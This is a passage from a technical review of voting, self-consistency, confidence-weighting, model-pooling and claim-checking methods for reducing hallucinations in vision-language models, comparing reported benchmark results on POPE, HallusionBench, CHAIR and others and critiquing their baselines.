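Different models may make different mistakes, so Tong and colleagues also combined answers from several models. Four models of similar size from different families each averaged between 52.11% and 61.30% across the six benchmarks, while a vote among them scored 63.75%. A vote among four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL scored 68.84%, slightly below the largest model's 69.90% alone, because the smaller models sometimes outvoted the largest, which was the most likely to be right. The gap was wider on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, where the vote scored 58.63% and the largest model 64.18%.

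Tong and colleagues therefore propose using the answer from whichever model is most consistent on a given question. They measure consistency by the entropy of each model's answers:

H = −(1 / log K) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here K is the number of options and pᵢ is the share of the model's samples that chose option i. H is 0 if all samples agree and 1 if they are spread evenly. Choosing the model with the lowest H raised the average to 66.56% for the four families and 71.68% for the four Qwen sizes, both above the best individual model. With only one model, the method is the same as majority voting.

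These comparisons may overstate the benefit of adding other models. The individual scores appear to be averages over single samples, since those on MathVista, a math benchmark, do not correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of its 540 questions. The entropy method uses 16 samples from each model, so a vote over the best model's own samples would be a fairer baseline. The method also assumes that consistent models are right, so a model that repeats a systematic error can override one that is correct but less consistent.

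### Larger gains in a smaller test

Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025), in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, found larger gains with only five samples. On MathVista, voting beat a single chain of thought by 8.5 to 10.4 points for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, scored 68.25% with a direct answer, 69.67% with one chain of thought and 79.62% with voting. Of the closed models, GPT-4o mini gained only 2.4 points over a single chain of thought, and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 0.5.

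The results on MMMU were less consistent. Compared with a single chain of thought, voting raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 7.1 points but lowered InternVL2.5-8B's by 2.3 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 1.1 points and Claude 3 Haiku gained 1.9.

The MathVista scores are consistent with a sample of only 211 questions, so ten points is about 21 questions. Chance is unlikely to explain such large gains for all three open models, but the baseline may explain some of the difference from other studies. The open models ran at temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9, apparently for the single responses as well as the votes. The study does not report greedy decoding separately, so some of the gains may come from voting removing errors that sampling introduced.

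Ahmadpour and colleagues also tested two models on MMBench, which mostly asks about recognizing things in images. Their 20 categories add up to 162 questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 132 right with direct answers, 128 with one chain of thought and 140 with voting. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 128, 138 and 139. Voting again made up for the harm from reasoning in Qwen, the open model, while nearly all of Gemini's gain came from reasoning. Each category has at most nine questions, too few to show much about which visual skills benefit.

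### Voting and self-verification

In the small open VLMs tested so far, self-checking has usually done worse than voting. A model that can check its own answers might still do better than voting, because a vote ignores the quality of the reasoning.

In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared majority voting with showing a model its own responses and asking it to choose the best. They mainly used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and sampled four or eight responses at a temperature of 0.6. They tested the models on 754 geometry problems from GeoQA and 1,000 questions from MathVista.

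With eight samples on MathVista, VLAA-Thinker-3B scored 65.6% with voting and 48.4% when it chose its own best response (self-verification). The scores were much closer for the strongest model, VL-Rethinker-7B, at 75.6% and 73.9%. Self-verification scored higher than voting in only two cases, both on GeoQA with four samples and both by less than half a point. Some of the self-verification failures may reflect poor instruction-following, since the VLAA models tended to solve the problem again instead of choosing a response.

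The study also compared voting with greedy decoding on GeoQA, which tests geometry problems rather than hallucination. Voting over four samples improved accuracy by 1.8 to 4.5 points for six models. Voting over eight samples, which the researchers tried on five of those models, improved it by 2.0 to 9.4 points.

Wu and colleagues then removed the image when the model was checking its responses, and report that models sometimes verified their answers better without it. Across the 20 combinations of model, benchmark and number of samples, verification scored higher without the image in ten, higher with it in nine, and the same in one. The models seem to have made little use of the image when checking. Such a verifier would be poorly suited to catching hallucinations, because it can recognize them only by comparing the response with the image.

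Ahmadpour and colleagues argue for self-refinement, in which the model criticizes its answer and then revises it. In their view, voting is ineffective when the model has misread the image, because every line of reasoning starts from the same mistake, while a model that revises its answer can re-examine the image. Their results varied by model. On MathVista, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 89.57% with self-refinement and 84.36% with voting, and GPT-4o mini scored 72.99% with self-refinement and 68.25% with voting. All three open models scored lower with self-refinement than with a direct answer.

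Sammani and colleagues tested self-refinement on HallusionBench, a hallucination benchmark, and their results do not support the argument for open models. Voting did better than self-refinement for ten of the 13 models, equally well for one and worse for two. Its average lead was 1.1 points, but it took longer (44.8 seconds against 11.2 for Qwen3-VL-4B). Self-refinement could greatly lower scores on RealWorldQA, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47.97% with it, compared with 66.01% with voting and 70.20% with a direct answer.

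Sammani and colleagues had each model write a final solution based on four of its own chains of thought. This scored lower than voting on HallusionBench for ten of the 13 models.

Selecting answers with a separate, stronger verifier can work better than voting. Ahmadpour and colleagues used Gemini to score the sampled answers on MMMU, and with four of the five models, selecting the highest-scoring answer beat voting. For the weaker models, however, this method adds Gemini's abilities, so the result does not compare two ways of using the same model.

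### POPE and newer models

A literature search found no direct test of plain voting on POPE. *Kestrel* (2026) and *SAVAA* (2026) both test other methods on POPE with Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, but neither includes voting as a baseline. Voting on direct answers should add little to greedy decoding. Voting on chains of thought could have more effect, but the RealWorldQA scores suggest reasoning might reduce accuracy on such simple visual questions.

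Parts of POPE also leave limited room for improvement. *SAVAA* reports that Qwen3-VL-8B, without any added method, answers 93.24% of questions correctly in the random setting and 88.48% in the popular setting, averaged over three image collections. To raise these scores, voting would have to fix some of the remaining errors without changing many right answers.

The two-point gain from voting in Xiao and Zhou's EventHallusion video test is similar in size to the gains on HallusionBench, but it is far less certain because the test may have been very small.

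Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Nine of the 13 models that Sammani and colleagues tested are in this range, as are all the models in Wu and colleagues' study. The newest models with a voting result on HallusionBench are the two Molmo2 models, which their developers described in a 2026 paper. A non-exhaustive search found no such result for a leading closed model released in 2026.

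Larger closed models may respond differently. Sammani and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on RealWorldQA without voting, and it scored 73.59% both when answering directly and when using a chain of thought. If reasoning doesn't lower a model's accuracy, voting would have no such loss to recover.

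## Votes across altered images, other models and confidence weights

To catch systematic errors that a plain vote doesn't remove, researchers have asked about altered versions of the image, given some answers more weight, and pooled answers from several models. These methods have usually gained about one point or nothing over a plain vote with the same number of answers in the same format. Most of the larger gains on hallucination benchmarks are measured against a single random answer.

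### Checking answers against altered images

A slightly tighter crop or a brighter exposure should not change the right answer to a question about an image. Zheng and Kurban (2026), in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, tested whether answers that survive such changes are more reliable. Their method, Perturbation-Grounded Selection, has four steps:

1. Sample eight chains of thought about the original image and extract the answers.
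2. Make six altered versions of the image: a center crop, a crop around the part that seems most relevant, a version with the background masked, one with different brightness and contrast, one with a slight rotation, and one at a different scale.
3. Sample four short answers, without reasoning, for each altered version.
4. Score every candidate answer and return the one with the highest score.

The score of a candidate answer c is

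g(c) = Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = c) + λ Σₘ wₘ ρₘ(c)

The first sum counts the reasoned answers that equal c. In the second sum, ρₘ(c) is the share of the four short answers to version m that equal c, and wₘ is the weight of that version. The number λ sets how much the altered versions count and was 2 in the main tests. If λ is 0, the method is a plain vote.

In one ViLP example, the prompt mentions that a seed grows into a tree, but the right answer for the picture is "leaf". Five of the eight reasoned answers were "seed" and three were "leaf", so a plain vote returns "seed". If every altered version had a weight of 1 and its four short answers were three "leaf" and one "seed", "leaf" would win with a score of 3 + 2 × 6 × 0.75 = 12, against 5 + 2 × 6 × 0.25 = 8 for "seed".

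This may not work against the language prior, because an answer that ignores the image should also survive changes to it.

Zheng and Kurban built a control that generates the same number of short answers, 24, from the original image and takes a majority vote over all 32 answers. They needed this control because the method differs from a plain vote in two other ways: it adds 24 answers, and those answers are in a different format. If altering the images helps, the method should beat the control.

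The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The plain vote counts only the eight reasoned answers.

| Benchmark | Model | Plain vote | Altered images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| TextVQA | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 78.8 | 81.7 | 81.3 |
| ViLP | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.2 | 52.3 | 53.7 |
| ViLP | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 49.9 | 49.5 | 49.4 |
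| MMMU | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.5 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| MMMU | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47.4 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| MATH-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| MATH-Vision | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 18.8 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, the method beat the plain vote by 31.8 points for Qwen. The control did slightly better, so the gain came from the short answers, not the altered images. More reasoned answers would probably not have helped, since a vote over four of them scored 57.0% and a vote over eight scored 54.4%. Six short answers, one for each altered version of the image, were enough to reach 85.9%.

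The audit does not show why Qwen's reasoned answers did so badly. The model may have misread the text while reasoning, or its final answers may have been in the wrong form, since the scoring requires a match with an annotator's answer. The effect was much smaller for LLaVA-OneVision, so its size depends on the model.

Of the four benchmarks, ViLP comes closest to testing hallucination, and the audit used the 600 questions whose answers contradict the language prior. For Qwen, the method scored 1.4 points below the control, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 0.6 points below. (According to the paper's text, all such intervals include zero, but this one, from its table, does not.) Over the three runs, the control got 834 of 1,800 answers wrong, and the method corrected only 13 of them. The overall scores imply that the method also got nearly 40 answers wrong that the control got right.

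The control and the method weight short answers differently. If all six versions have a weight of 1, each short answer counts as half a vote in the method but as a full vote in the control. Raising λ to 4 removes this difference. The method then scored 89.0% on TextVQA, 1.4 points above the control, and 52.0% on ViLP, 1.7 points below it. The altered images might help a little with reading text, but there is still no sign that they help against the language prior.

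The short answers did depend on the images. In an earlier run, replacing the altered images with blank ones cut accuracy from 87.7% to 7.9% on TextVQA and from 46.2% to 0.4% on part of ViLP. Zheng and Kurban also measured how much support an answer lost when a crop removed the relevant part of the image. On ViLP the loss was large, but it had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether the method beat the control on a given question. An answer that depends on the image can still be wrong if the model misreads the image.

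The audit tests two open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks, which do not include POPE, CHAIR or HallusionBench. Zheng and Kurban designed the alterations by hand, so a learned set might carry more information. Larger models or more samples could also give a different result.

### Averaging probabilities instead of counting answers

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, combine altered inputs before the model has finished an answer. They make N altered copies of the image and prompt, compute the next-token probabilities for each copy, and average them:

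p̄(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(v)

Here pᵢ(v) is the probability of token v for copy i. The method adds the token with the highest average to the text and repeats the step, so all copies continue from the same text.

Averaging uses the probabilities that a vote discards. Suppose three copies give "Yes" probabilities of 55%, 55% and 10%. A vote over the most probable answers returns "Yes" by two to one, but the average probability of "Yes" is 40%, so averaging returns "No". If the inputs are identical, the average equals the original probabilities and the method is the same as greedy decoding.

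Kaya and colleagues tested the method with SmolVLM2-2.2B on 1,000 yes/no questions from AMBER, a hallucination benchmark. The model alone scored 68.7%, and a plain vote over eight sampled answers scored 70.4%. A vote over greedy answers to eight altered inputs scored 72.7%. Averaging over eight altered inputs, also with greedy decoding, scored 75.4%. The 2.7-point difference is therefore a fair comparison of averaging with voting, at least for this model.

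The gain over the plain vote is harder to interpret, because it seems to come from the altered prompts. In a later test with 16 copies, altering only the text gave 77.3%, while altering only the images gave 64.7%, four points below the model alone. The text alterations included typing errors, missing words and reordered sentences. The method followed each altered prompt with "In other words," and the original prompt. When Kaya and colleagues left out this repetition, accuracy with both kinds of alteration fell from 75.9% to 60.0%. Part of the benefit may come from stating the question twice. Repeating the original prompt without errors would test this.

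Answer format also distorts some of the study's other results. On GQA, which contains questions about everyday images, both the model alone and the plain vote scored 0%. On AI2D, which contains questions about diagrams, the model alone scored 68.5% and the plain vote 3.1%. These low scores suggest that many answers were in a format the scoring program did not accept. The study's average gain over all nine benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how much averaging reduces hallucination.

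### Combining regions of an image

A small object may be easier to recognize in a crop than in the full picture. *MRFD* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the full image with three crops. It chooses the crops using the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to a step.

The model first responds to the question once for each of the four views. The method averages the logits over each response, turns them into probabilities, and measures how far these lie from the mean of all four views. This distance, Jₖ for view k, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It determines the weight of the view:

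wₖ = exp(−Jₖ/γ) / Σᵢ exp(−Jᵢ/γ)

In a test on 3,000 questions, correct responses typically had a divergence of about 0.02 and hallucinated ones 0.06 to 0.07. With γ set to 0.02, a view with a divergence of 0.06 gets about a seventh of the weight of a view with 0.02. The method then adds each first response to the prompt for its view, runs the model on all four views again, and combines their logits with these weights at every token.

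MRFD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the COCO part of POPE, averaged over the three settings, from 80.57% with one randomly sampled answer to 86.50%. The published precision and F1 imply that the share of questions about absent objects that the model wrongly answered "yes" fell from about 23% to 11%. The share of captions with an invented object, at up to 64 tokens per caption, fell from 26.2% to 14.1%.

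The closest comparison to a matched control is a version that used only the full image but kept the other steps. It scored 82.77%, so the crops account for at most 3.7 of the 5.9 points. They may account for less, because the full method combines four passes through the model, while this version has a single view. Some of the 3.7 points may come from reducing the randomness of sampling.

Agreement between regions is also an imperfect guide to the truth. If a laptop appears in only one of three crops, "No" is correct for the other two but wrong for the whole image. The crop with the laptop would then disagree with the others, and its correct answer could receive less weight.

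### Combining several captions

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Look, Compare, Decide*, leave the image unchanged and vary the text that accompanies it. Their method, MVP, has the model write three captions of the same image: one that starts from the overall scene, one ordinary description, and one that focuses on details. The model then receives the question with each caption in turn and generates three continuations, one from each of the three most probable first tokens, decoding greedily after that token.

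Each line ends in an answer, whose certainty score is the gap between the two highest token probabilities where the answer appears. MVP multiplies this score by the probability of the line's first token, adds the results for each answer over all nine lines, and returns the answer with the highest total. It can also weight some captions more than others. In one example, greedy decoding wrongly reported a cup with a certainty of 0.02, while a line that began with "Based" correctly answered "no" with a certainty of 0.92.

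For LLaVA-1.5 on the COCO part of POPE, MVP raised F1 from 81.33 to 90.82 on random questions, from 80.06 to 87.47 on popular ones, and from 77.57 to 82.51 on adversarial ones. The average gain is 7.28 points. The paper gives it as 21.84, which is the sum of the three gains.

MVP raised these scores mainly by helping LLaVA-1.5 find the many objects it had missed in the pictures, so the gains do not show that the model hallucinated less. The published precision and recall imply that the rate of wrong "yes" answers about absent objects rose from about 9% to 16% on popular questions and from 15% to 24% on adversarial ones, and stayed at about 6% on random ones. One possible cause is that the captions mentioned objects that were not there.

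The comparison is also far from equal, because the baseline is one randomly sampled answer, while MVP needs three captions and nine lines of text. On adversarial questions, accuracy was 79.33% without captions, between 80.36% and 80.73% with one caption, and 81.50% with all three, so the captions added about two points. A fair control would answer repeatedly without captions, using the same amount of text in total.

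Qu and colleagues also ran MVP with visual contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores computed from a noisy copy of the image. Compared with MVP under ordinary sampling, the combination raised accuracy from 81.50% to 82.56% on adversarial questions but lowered it from 91.10% to 89.73% on random ones.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A vote can also give more weight to the responses that seem most reliable. Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026), in *VisConf*, judge each response by two measures. Self-certainty is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Visual engagement is the share of the model's attention that goes to the image instead of the text. The method averages each measure over the response, with self-certainty rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two averages. It then ranks the N responses by this product and gives the response with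 rank r a weight of

w = (N − r) / (N − 1)

With five responses, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If the first two answers are right, their weights total 1.75 and beat three matching wrong answers, whose weights total 0.75.

The test covered three open models of up to about 8 billion parameters, three general reasoning benchmarks, and votes over 8, 16 and 32 chains of thought. The weighted vote scored 56.36% on average, compared with 55.38% for a plain vote and 50.80% for a single random response. Both votes used the same responses, so the 0.98-point gain measures the effect of the weights. None of the benchmarks was designed to measure hallucination.

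The weights helped most when the right answer was already close to winning the vote. For InternVL3-8B with 32 responses, the weighted vote beat the plain vote by 12 points on questions where 13 to 15 responses were right, but by only one point where one to four were right. When a model makes the same error in most responses, few right ones are left to reweight. The two measures behind the weights also separate right responses from wrong ones only weakly. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, responses that scored high on both were right 49.5% of the time, compared with 43.4% for those that scored low on both.

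For direct one-word answers, these weights should make almost no difference. Every sample starts from the same image and prompt, so the model's probabilities and attention at the first token are the same whichever word it draws. All the responses then get the same weight, which makes the weighted vote a plain vote.

The audit by Zheng and Kurban included two other confidence-weighted votes, with the same total of 32 answers as the control. On ViLP, both scored 54.0% for Qwen, against 53.7% for the control. For LLaVA-OneVision, they scored 50.1% and 50.4%, against 49.4%. Confidence weights may add a little on questions that oppose the language prior, but differences of this size could be due to chance. Choosing the single answer with the highest self-certainty did worse for Qwen, at 50.9%. The audit's tables label this last method "SC", which many other papers use for self-consistency, and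 label plain voting "MV".

### Pooling answers from different models

Till and colleagues tested pooling on text with a method they call consortium voting, which divides 40 sampled answers equally among several models and returns the most frequent one. They compared it with 40 answers from a single model, using a chain of thought in both cases.

Each team consisted of two or more models from a pool of 15, and the test covered 11 sets of questions on reasoning and general knowledge. Among 586 teams of strong models with similar abilities, the pooled vote beat a vote among answers from the team's best member alone 92% of the time. The average relative gain was 1.33%, which would raise a score of 75% to about 76%. For random teams, the average gain was only 0.22%. Weaker models can outvote a stronger one, as Tong and colleagues also found with VLMs.

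These results do not show how well pooling works on images. VLMs from different developers often use similar image encoders and training pictures, so they may make the same perceptual errors. But a second model could capture a detail that the first model's encoder lost.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Models*, tested pooling on hallucination benchmarks. Their method, ATED, combines two or three VLMs at every token. The models must share a vocabulary so that ATED can match their scores token by token. Within each model, ATED also applies contrastive decoding with a noisy copy of the image. It then chooses model weights that minimize the entropy, or uncertainty, of the combined probabilities. The search for these weights starts with the most certain model and adds another only if doing so lowers the entropy.

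On yes/no questions, this rule should nearly always select a single model. Suppose one model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% and another gives "No" a probability of 70%. Any mixture is less certain than the first model, so the first model gets all the weight. ATED then returns the most certain model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

ATED averaged 86.5% on POPE across the three settings when it combined LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT. LLaVA-NeXT, the best of these models alone, averaged 80.6% with random sampling. ATED uses more compute, since it runs three models on two versions of the image. SID, a decoding method that needs only one model, averaged 85.9% with LLaVA-1.5, so most of ATED's gain was possible without combining models.

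A separate test on POPE provided a matched control for the choice of weights. The same models averaged 84.2% with equal weights and 87.3% with ATED's weights. This suggests that the most certain model was more often right than an equal mixture of all three.

When ATED combined LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, 15.3% of captions contained an invented object, compared with 24.8% for LLaVA-1.5 alone. But the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 8.9% to 10.9%. This could happen if the captions mentioned fewer objects overall, or if the invented objects were concentrated in fewer captions.

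The POPE scores also allow a rough comparison of pooling and contrastive decoding. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 80.4% with ordinary sampling and 82.7% with visual contrastive decoding. Pooling the three models gave an average of 83.7% without contrastive decoding and 86.5% with it. The gain from using both methods was close to the sum of their separate gains, but ATED pools token probabilities from different models instead of counting answers from one model, as self-consistency does. Both methods may also have gained from reducing the same randomness, since the baseline was a single random sample.

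## Consistency methods for image descriptions

Some methods that check an image description's claims against the image have cut the share of invented objects by more than half. There is little evidence that relying on agreement between sampled descriptions alone would reduce it as much.

A majority vote cannot choose between long captions, because sampled captions almost never match word for word. Even if two samples had a 90% chance of having the same token at every step, all 100 tokens of a 100-token caption would match only about three times in 100,000. Researchers have instead tried choosing the caption that agrees most with the others, or splitting captions into single claims and then voting on or checking each one.

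### Agreement between captions

Choosing the caption that agrees most with the others is a general form of majority voting. From N sampled captions, it returns

ŷ = argmaxᵧ (1/N) Σⱼ U(y, yⱼ)

where U measures how similar two captions are. This is minimum Bayes risk decoding, and *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the result as the most central of the samples. If U is 1 when two final answers are identical and 0 otherwise, the rule is the same as majority voting, as *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) both show.

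Suppose a model writes five captions for a photograph that shows a plate of broccoli, a glass, a napkin and a salt shaker, but no fork. The similarity of two captions is the number of objects they share divided by the number of different objects they mention between them.

| Caption | Objects mentioned | Average similarity to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plate, broccoli, glass | 0.69 |
| 2 | plate, broccoli, glass, fork | 0.68 |
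| 3 | plate, broccoli, glass, napkin | 0.59 |
| 4 | plate, broccoli, fork | 0.51 |
| 5 | plate, broccoli, glass, salt shaker | 0.59 |

Caption 1 wins. It does not mention a fork, but it also leaves out the napkin and the salt shaker. The result is fragile, because caption 2 would have won if caption 5 had also mentioned a fork.

Voting on each object separately has a similar problem. The plate and the broccoli appear in five captions, the glass in four, the fork in two, and the napkin and the salt shaker in one each. Keeping only objects that appear in at least three captions removes the fork, but also the napkin and the salt shaker. That leaves three of the five real objects, slightly fewer than the 3.2 in an average caption. No threshold removes the fork and keeps the napkin and the salt shaker, because the fork appears in more captions than either of them.

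This could easily happen, since the language prior can lead a model to invent the same object repeatedly, while small real objects are mentioned only occasionally. In Zheng and colleagues' test, which used five prompts per image, dropping every object that appeared in only one response would still have left about 70% of the mentions of invented objects.

*Patch Matters* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2025) checks rare details instead of dropping them. The method collects several descriptions of each part of an image, and a language model sorts their statements into those that agree, contradict each other or appear only once. A separate model then scores how well the contradictory and unique statements match the image, and those with high enough scores go into the final description.

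*Connecting the Dots* (2025) tests merging descriptions without a further check against the image. The task was to find which object in a picture a phrase refers to. The method sampled five descriptions of each candidate region, and a language model combined their most consistent details. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.5%. Selecting consistent details may have removed some errors, but the test did not count hallucinations.

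### Why short questions help

VLMs sometimes mention an object in a caption and then deny that it is there when asked directly. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 images and then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was in the image. It answered "No" about 10% of the time.

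These denials are usually right. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) checked 100 short questions per model by hand. When LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "No", it was right 94% of the time about whether an object was present, 80% about attributes such as color, and 77% about relations between objects. With so few questions, these figures are approximate.

A likely reason is that a short answer has no long text before it to strengthen the language prior. If so, the model can detect some of its hallucinations, but it will still miss those that come from misreading the image.

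In *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a language model splits a caption into short statements, and the VLM answers "True or False?" for each one. The method accepts a statement if "True" is sufficiently more probable than "False". A language model then rewrites the caption to remove the statements that fail this test.

### The Self-Validation Framework

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, combine sampling with a check on each object. The Self-Validation Framework, which they published in January 2026, has four steps:

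1. Sample several detailed captions of the image at a temperature of 0.5.
2. Extract the objects that each caption mentions.
3. Give the model the image and the prompt "Describe any element of the image with only one word or phrase." The probability that it would answer with a given object is that object's confidence score.
4. Either select the caption whose objects have the highest average score, or delete every sentence containing a low-scoring object and have the model merge what remains into a new caption.

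The score separates real objects from invented ones fairly well. A randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one 85% of the time. The figure is 69% when objects are scored by the probability the model gave them while writing the caption.

Liu, Wen and colleagues call this check "language-prior-free", but it removes only the influence of the caption's earlier text. The model could still assign higher probabilities to objects that are common in its training data. The score also depends on how prominent an object is, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1. A salt shaker in a crowded picture might score low even if the model would recognize it when asked.

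The table shows results on 500 COCO images. The baseline is greedy decoding, selection uses ten captions, and merging uses three. For captions, the recall used in F1 is the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

| Model | Method | Captions with an invented object (CHAIRs, %) | Invented share of mentions (CHAIRi, %) | F1 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Greedy | 50.0 | 15.4 | 75.1 | 100.6 |
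| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Selection | 28.8 | 7.3 | 76.7 | 98.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Merging | 22.8 | 5.3 | 76.1 | 115.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Greedy | 35.6 | 9.9 | 74.4 | 175.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Selection | 16.6 | 4.1 | 72.7 | 172.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Merging | 8.4 | 3.1 | 70.6 | 156.9 |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, merging lowered CHAIRi from 15.4% to 5.3%, a relative reduction of 65.6%. The captions did not get shorter and the baseline used greedy decoding, so neither caption length nor the removal of sampling noise explains the gain. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the captions contained fewer hallucinated objects but F1 fell, which means they also left out more real objects.

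The benchmark may favor the method because, by default, the framework checks for the same 80 object types and synonyms that CHAIR counts. Hallucination still fell when the model had to identify the objects itself, but by less.

The study did not test a vote based only on agreement. The closest comparison is merging captions without deleting any sentences, which made hallucination worse. Merging differs from voting, however, because a merged caption can include an object that only one sample mentioned.

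The number of captions affected selection and merging differently. With selection, using ten captions instead of one lowered CHAIRs from 50.2% to 28.8%, but recall also fell from 77.1% to 70.4%. A caption that mentions only a few prominent objects gets a high average score, which may explain the drop in recall.

Merging extra captions mainly restored missing details. It raised recall from 63.3% with one caption to 66.7%, with little benefit beyond three captions, but did not reduce hallucination. The reduction in hallucination therefore came from the object check, which works even on a single caption. Making the check stricter lowered CHAIRs from 49.6% to 22.8%, but also lowered recall from 77.8% to 66.7%.

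### Voting on single claims with TACO

TACO, presented in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Xuan and colleagues, EACL 2026), comes closer to majority voting because it takes several answers about each claim. A Claude language model first turns a description into yes/no questions that each cover one fact, such as "Is there a truck?", and rewords each question in several ways. The VLM answers every version. Claude then uses the answers to correct the description, without seeing the image.

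The self-consistency version of TACO measures confidence in the majority answer by the share of answers that agree with it. Another version weights each agreeing answer by its probability. Both versions reword the question because sampling the same yes/no question repeatedly produces too little variation in the answers. On POPE, the reworded questions produced more disagreement when the majority answer was wrong, so agreement is some evidence that the answer is correct.

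The next table shows results for the self-consistency version on AMBER, a benchmark with 1,004 images to describe. Each cell gives the percentage before and after applying TACO.

| Model | Invented share of mentions | Descriptions with a hallucination | Real objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.7 → 6.5 | 49.5 → 29.1 | 51.1 → 48.5 |
| CogVLM2 | 11.3 → 7.6 | 50.9 → 36.6 | 61.9 → 59.1 |
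| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.7 → 5.3 | 34.8 → 28.4 | 63.3 → 61.9 |

With TACO, all three models hallucinated less, but their coverage fell by 1.4 to 2.8 points. The improvement for LLaVA-1.5-7B may be overstated, however. Han, Hao and colleagues report that without any added method, 7.8% of this model's object mentions on AMBER were invented and 36.4% of its descriptions contained a hallucination. These rates are much closer to the model's results with TACO than to the baseline TACO was compared against.

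The gain on POPE also depends on the baseline. TACO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy from 81.6% to 87.1%, but the 81.6% comes from random sampling. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (Han, Cho and Hong, 2026) reports 85.5% for the same model when it gives the more probable answer. The probability-weighted version of TACO scored 85.8% without rewording and 87.4% with it, so rewording seems to add about 1.6 points. The rest of the gain probably comes from removing sampling noise, because each POPE question covers a single fact and, without rewording, TACO does little more than find the more probable answer.

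Results for the other models were mixed. On POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 1.5 points, while CogVLM2 lost about one point when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions. On HallusionBench, again with Claude's questions, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 55.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 53.1% to 59.3% for CogVLM2. Part of this gain may come from correcting a bias towards "yes". LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered "yes" 12 percentage points too often, and TACO removed the excess.

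TACO needs many more model calls than generating a single description. Checking ten facts with five wordings each takes 50 answers from the VLM and 12 calls to the language model. The study did not test descriptions with only one question per fact, so it does not show how much of their improvement comes from voting.

### Agreement at every token

Integrative Decoding, presented at ICLR 2025, builds agreement into the writing of a new answer. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, first sample k responses to a prompt x. They then make k new prompts, each containing x, one of the responses rⱼ, and x again with an instruction to answer once more. At each step, the method chooses the token with the highest total log probability across these prompts:

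yₜ = argmaxᵥ Σⱼ log p(v | x, rⱼ, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

All k prompts then continue with the chosen token. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so one very low probability can block a token. Suppose three prompts give "fork" probabilities of 60%, 50% and 1%, and each gives "glass" 30%. "Fork" has the higher average, but "glass" is chosen because it has the higher product (0.027 against 0.003).

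The main tests used six text-only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual descriptions, the method raised F1 by 1.6 to 8.5 points over greedy decoding. For Llama-3-8B, precision rose from 90.0% to 92.2% and recall from 70.7% to 77.7%. Another method, which extracted the content shared by several responses and wrote a new answer from it, reached 92.5% precision but only 47.3% recall, because it left out many true details, as the threshold did in the broccoli example.

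Cheng and colleagues also asked models to pick the most consistent response themselves. This was less reliable, because the models tended to choose whichever response came first. However, with four sampled responses, Integrative Decoding took about 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding.

A literature search found no test of Integrative Decoding on VLMs. The nearest equivalent is MRFD, which also puts earlier responses back into the prompts and combines the scores at each token, but it also uses crops of the image. Integrative Decoding's results on text may not carry over to images. If most of the sampled captions mention a fork that isn't in the image, the prompts would make the model more likely to mention it again, and the added text could further weaken the influence of the image.

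### Fewer inventions or shorter captions

A caption can avoid invented objects by leaving out details. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) therefore reports both hallucination scores and the share of labelled objects that captions mention. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts missing facts as well as hallucinated ones, so short, cautious captions do not look better than they are.

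The method by Han, Cho and Hong shows why this matters. It takes a greedy caption and compares how probable each sentence is with the real image and with a blank input:

E(c) = [log p(c | image) − log p(c | blank)] / number of tokens in c

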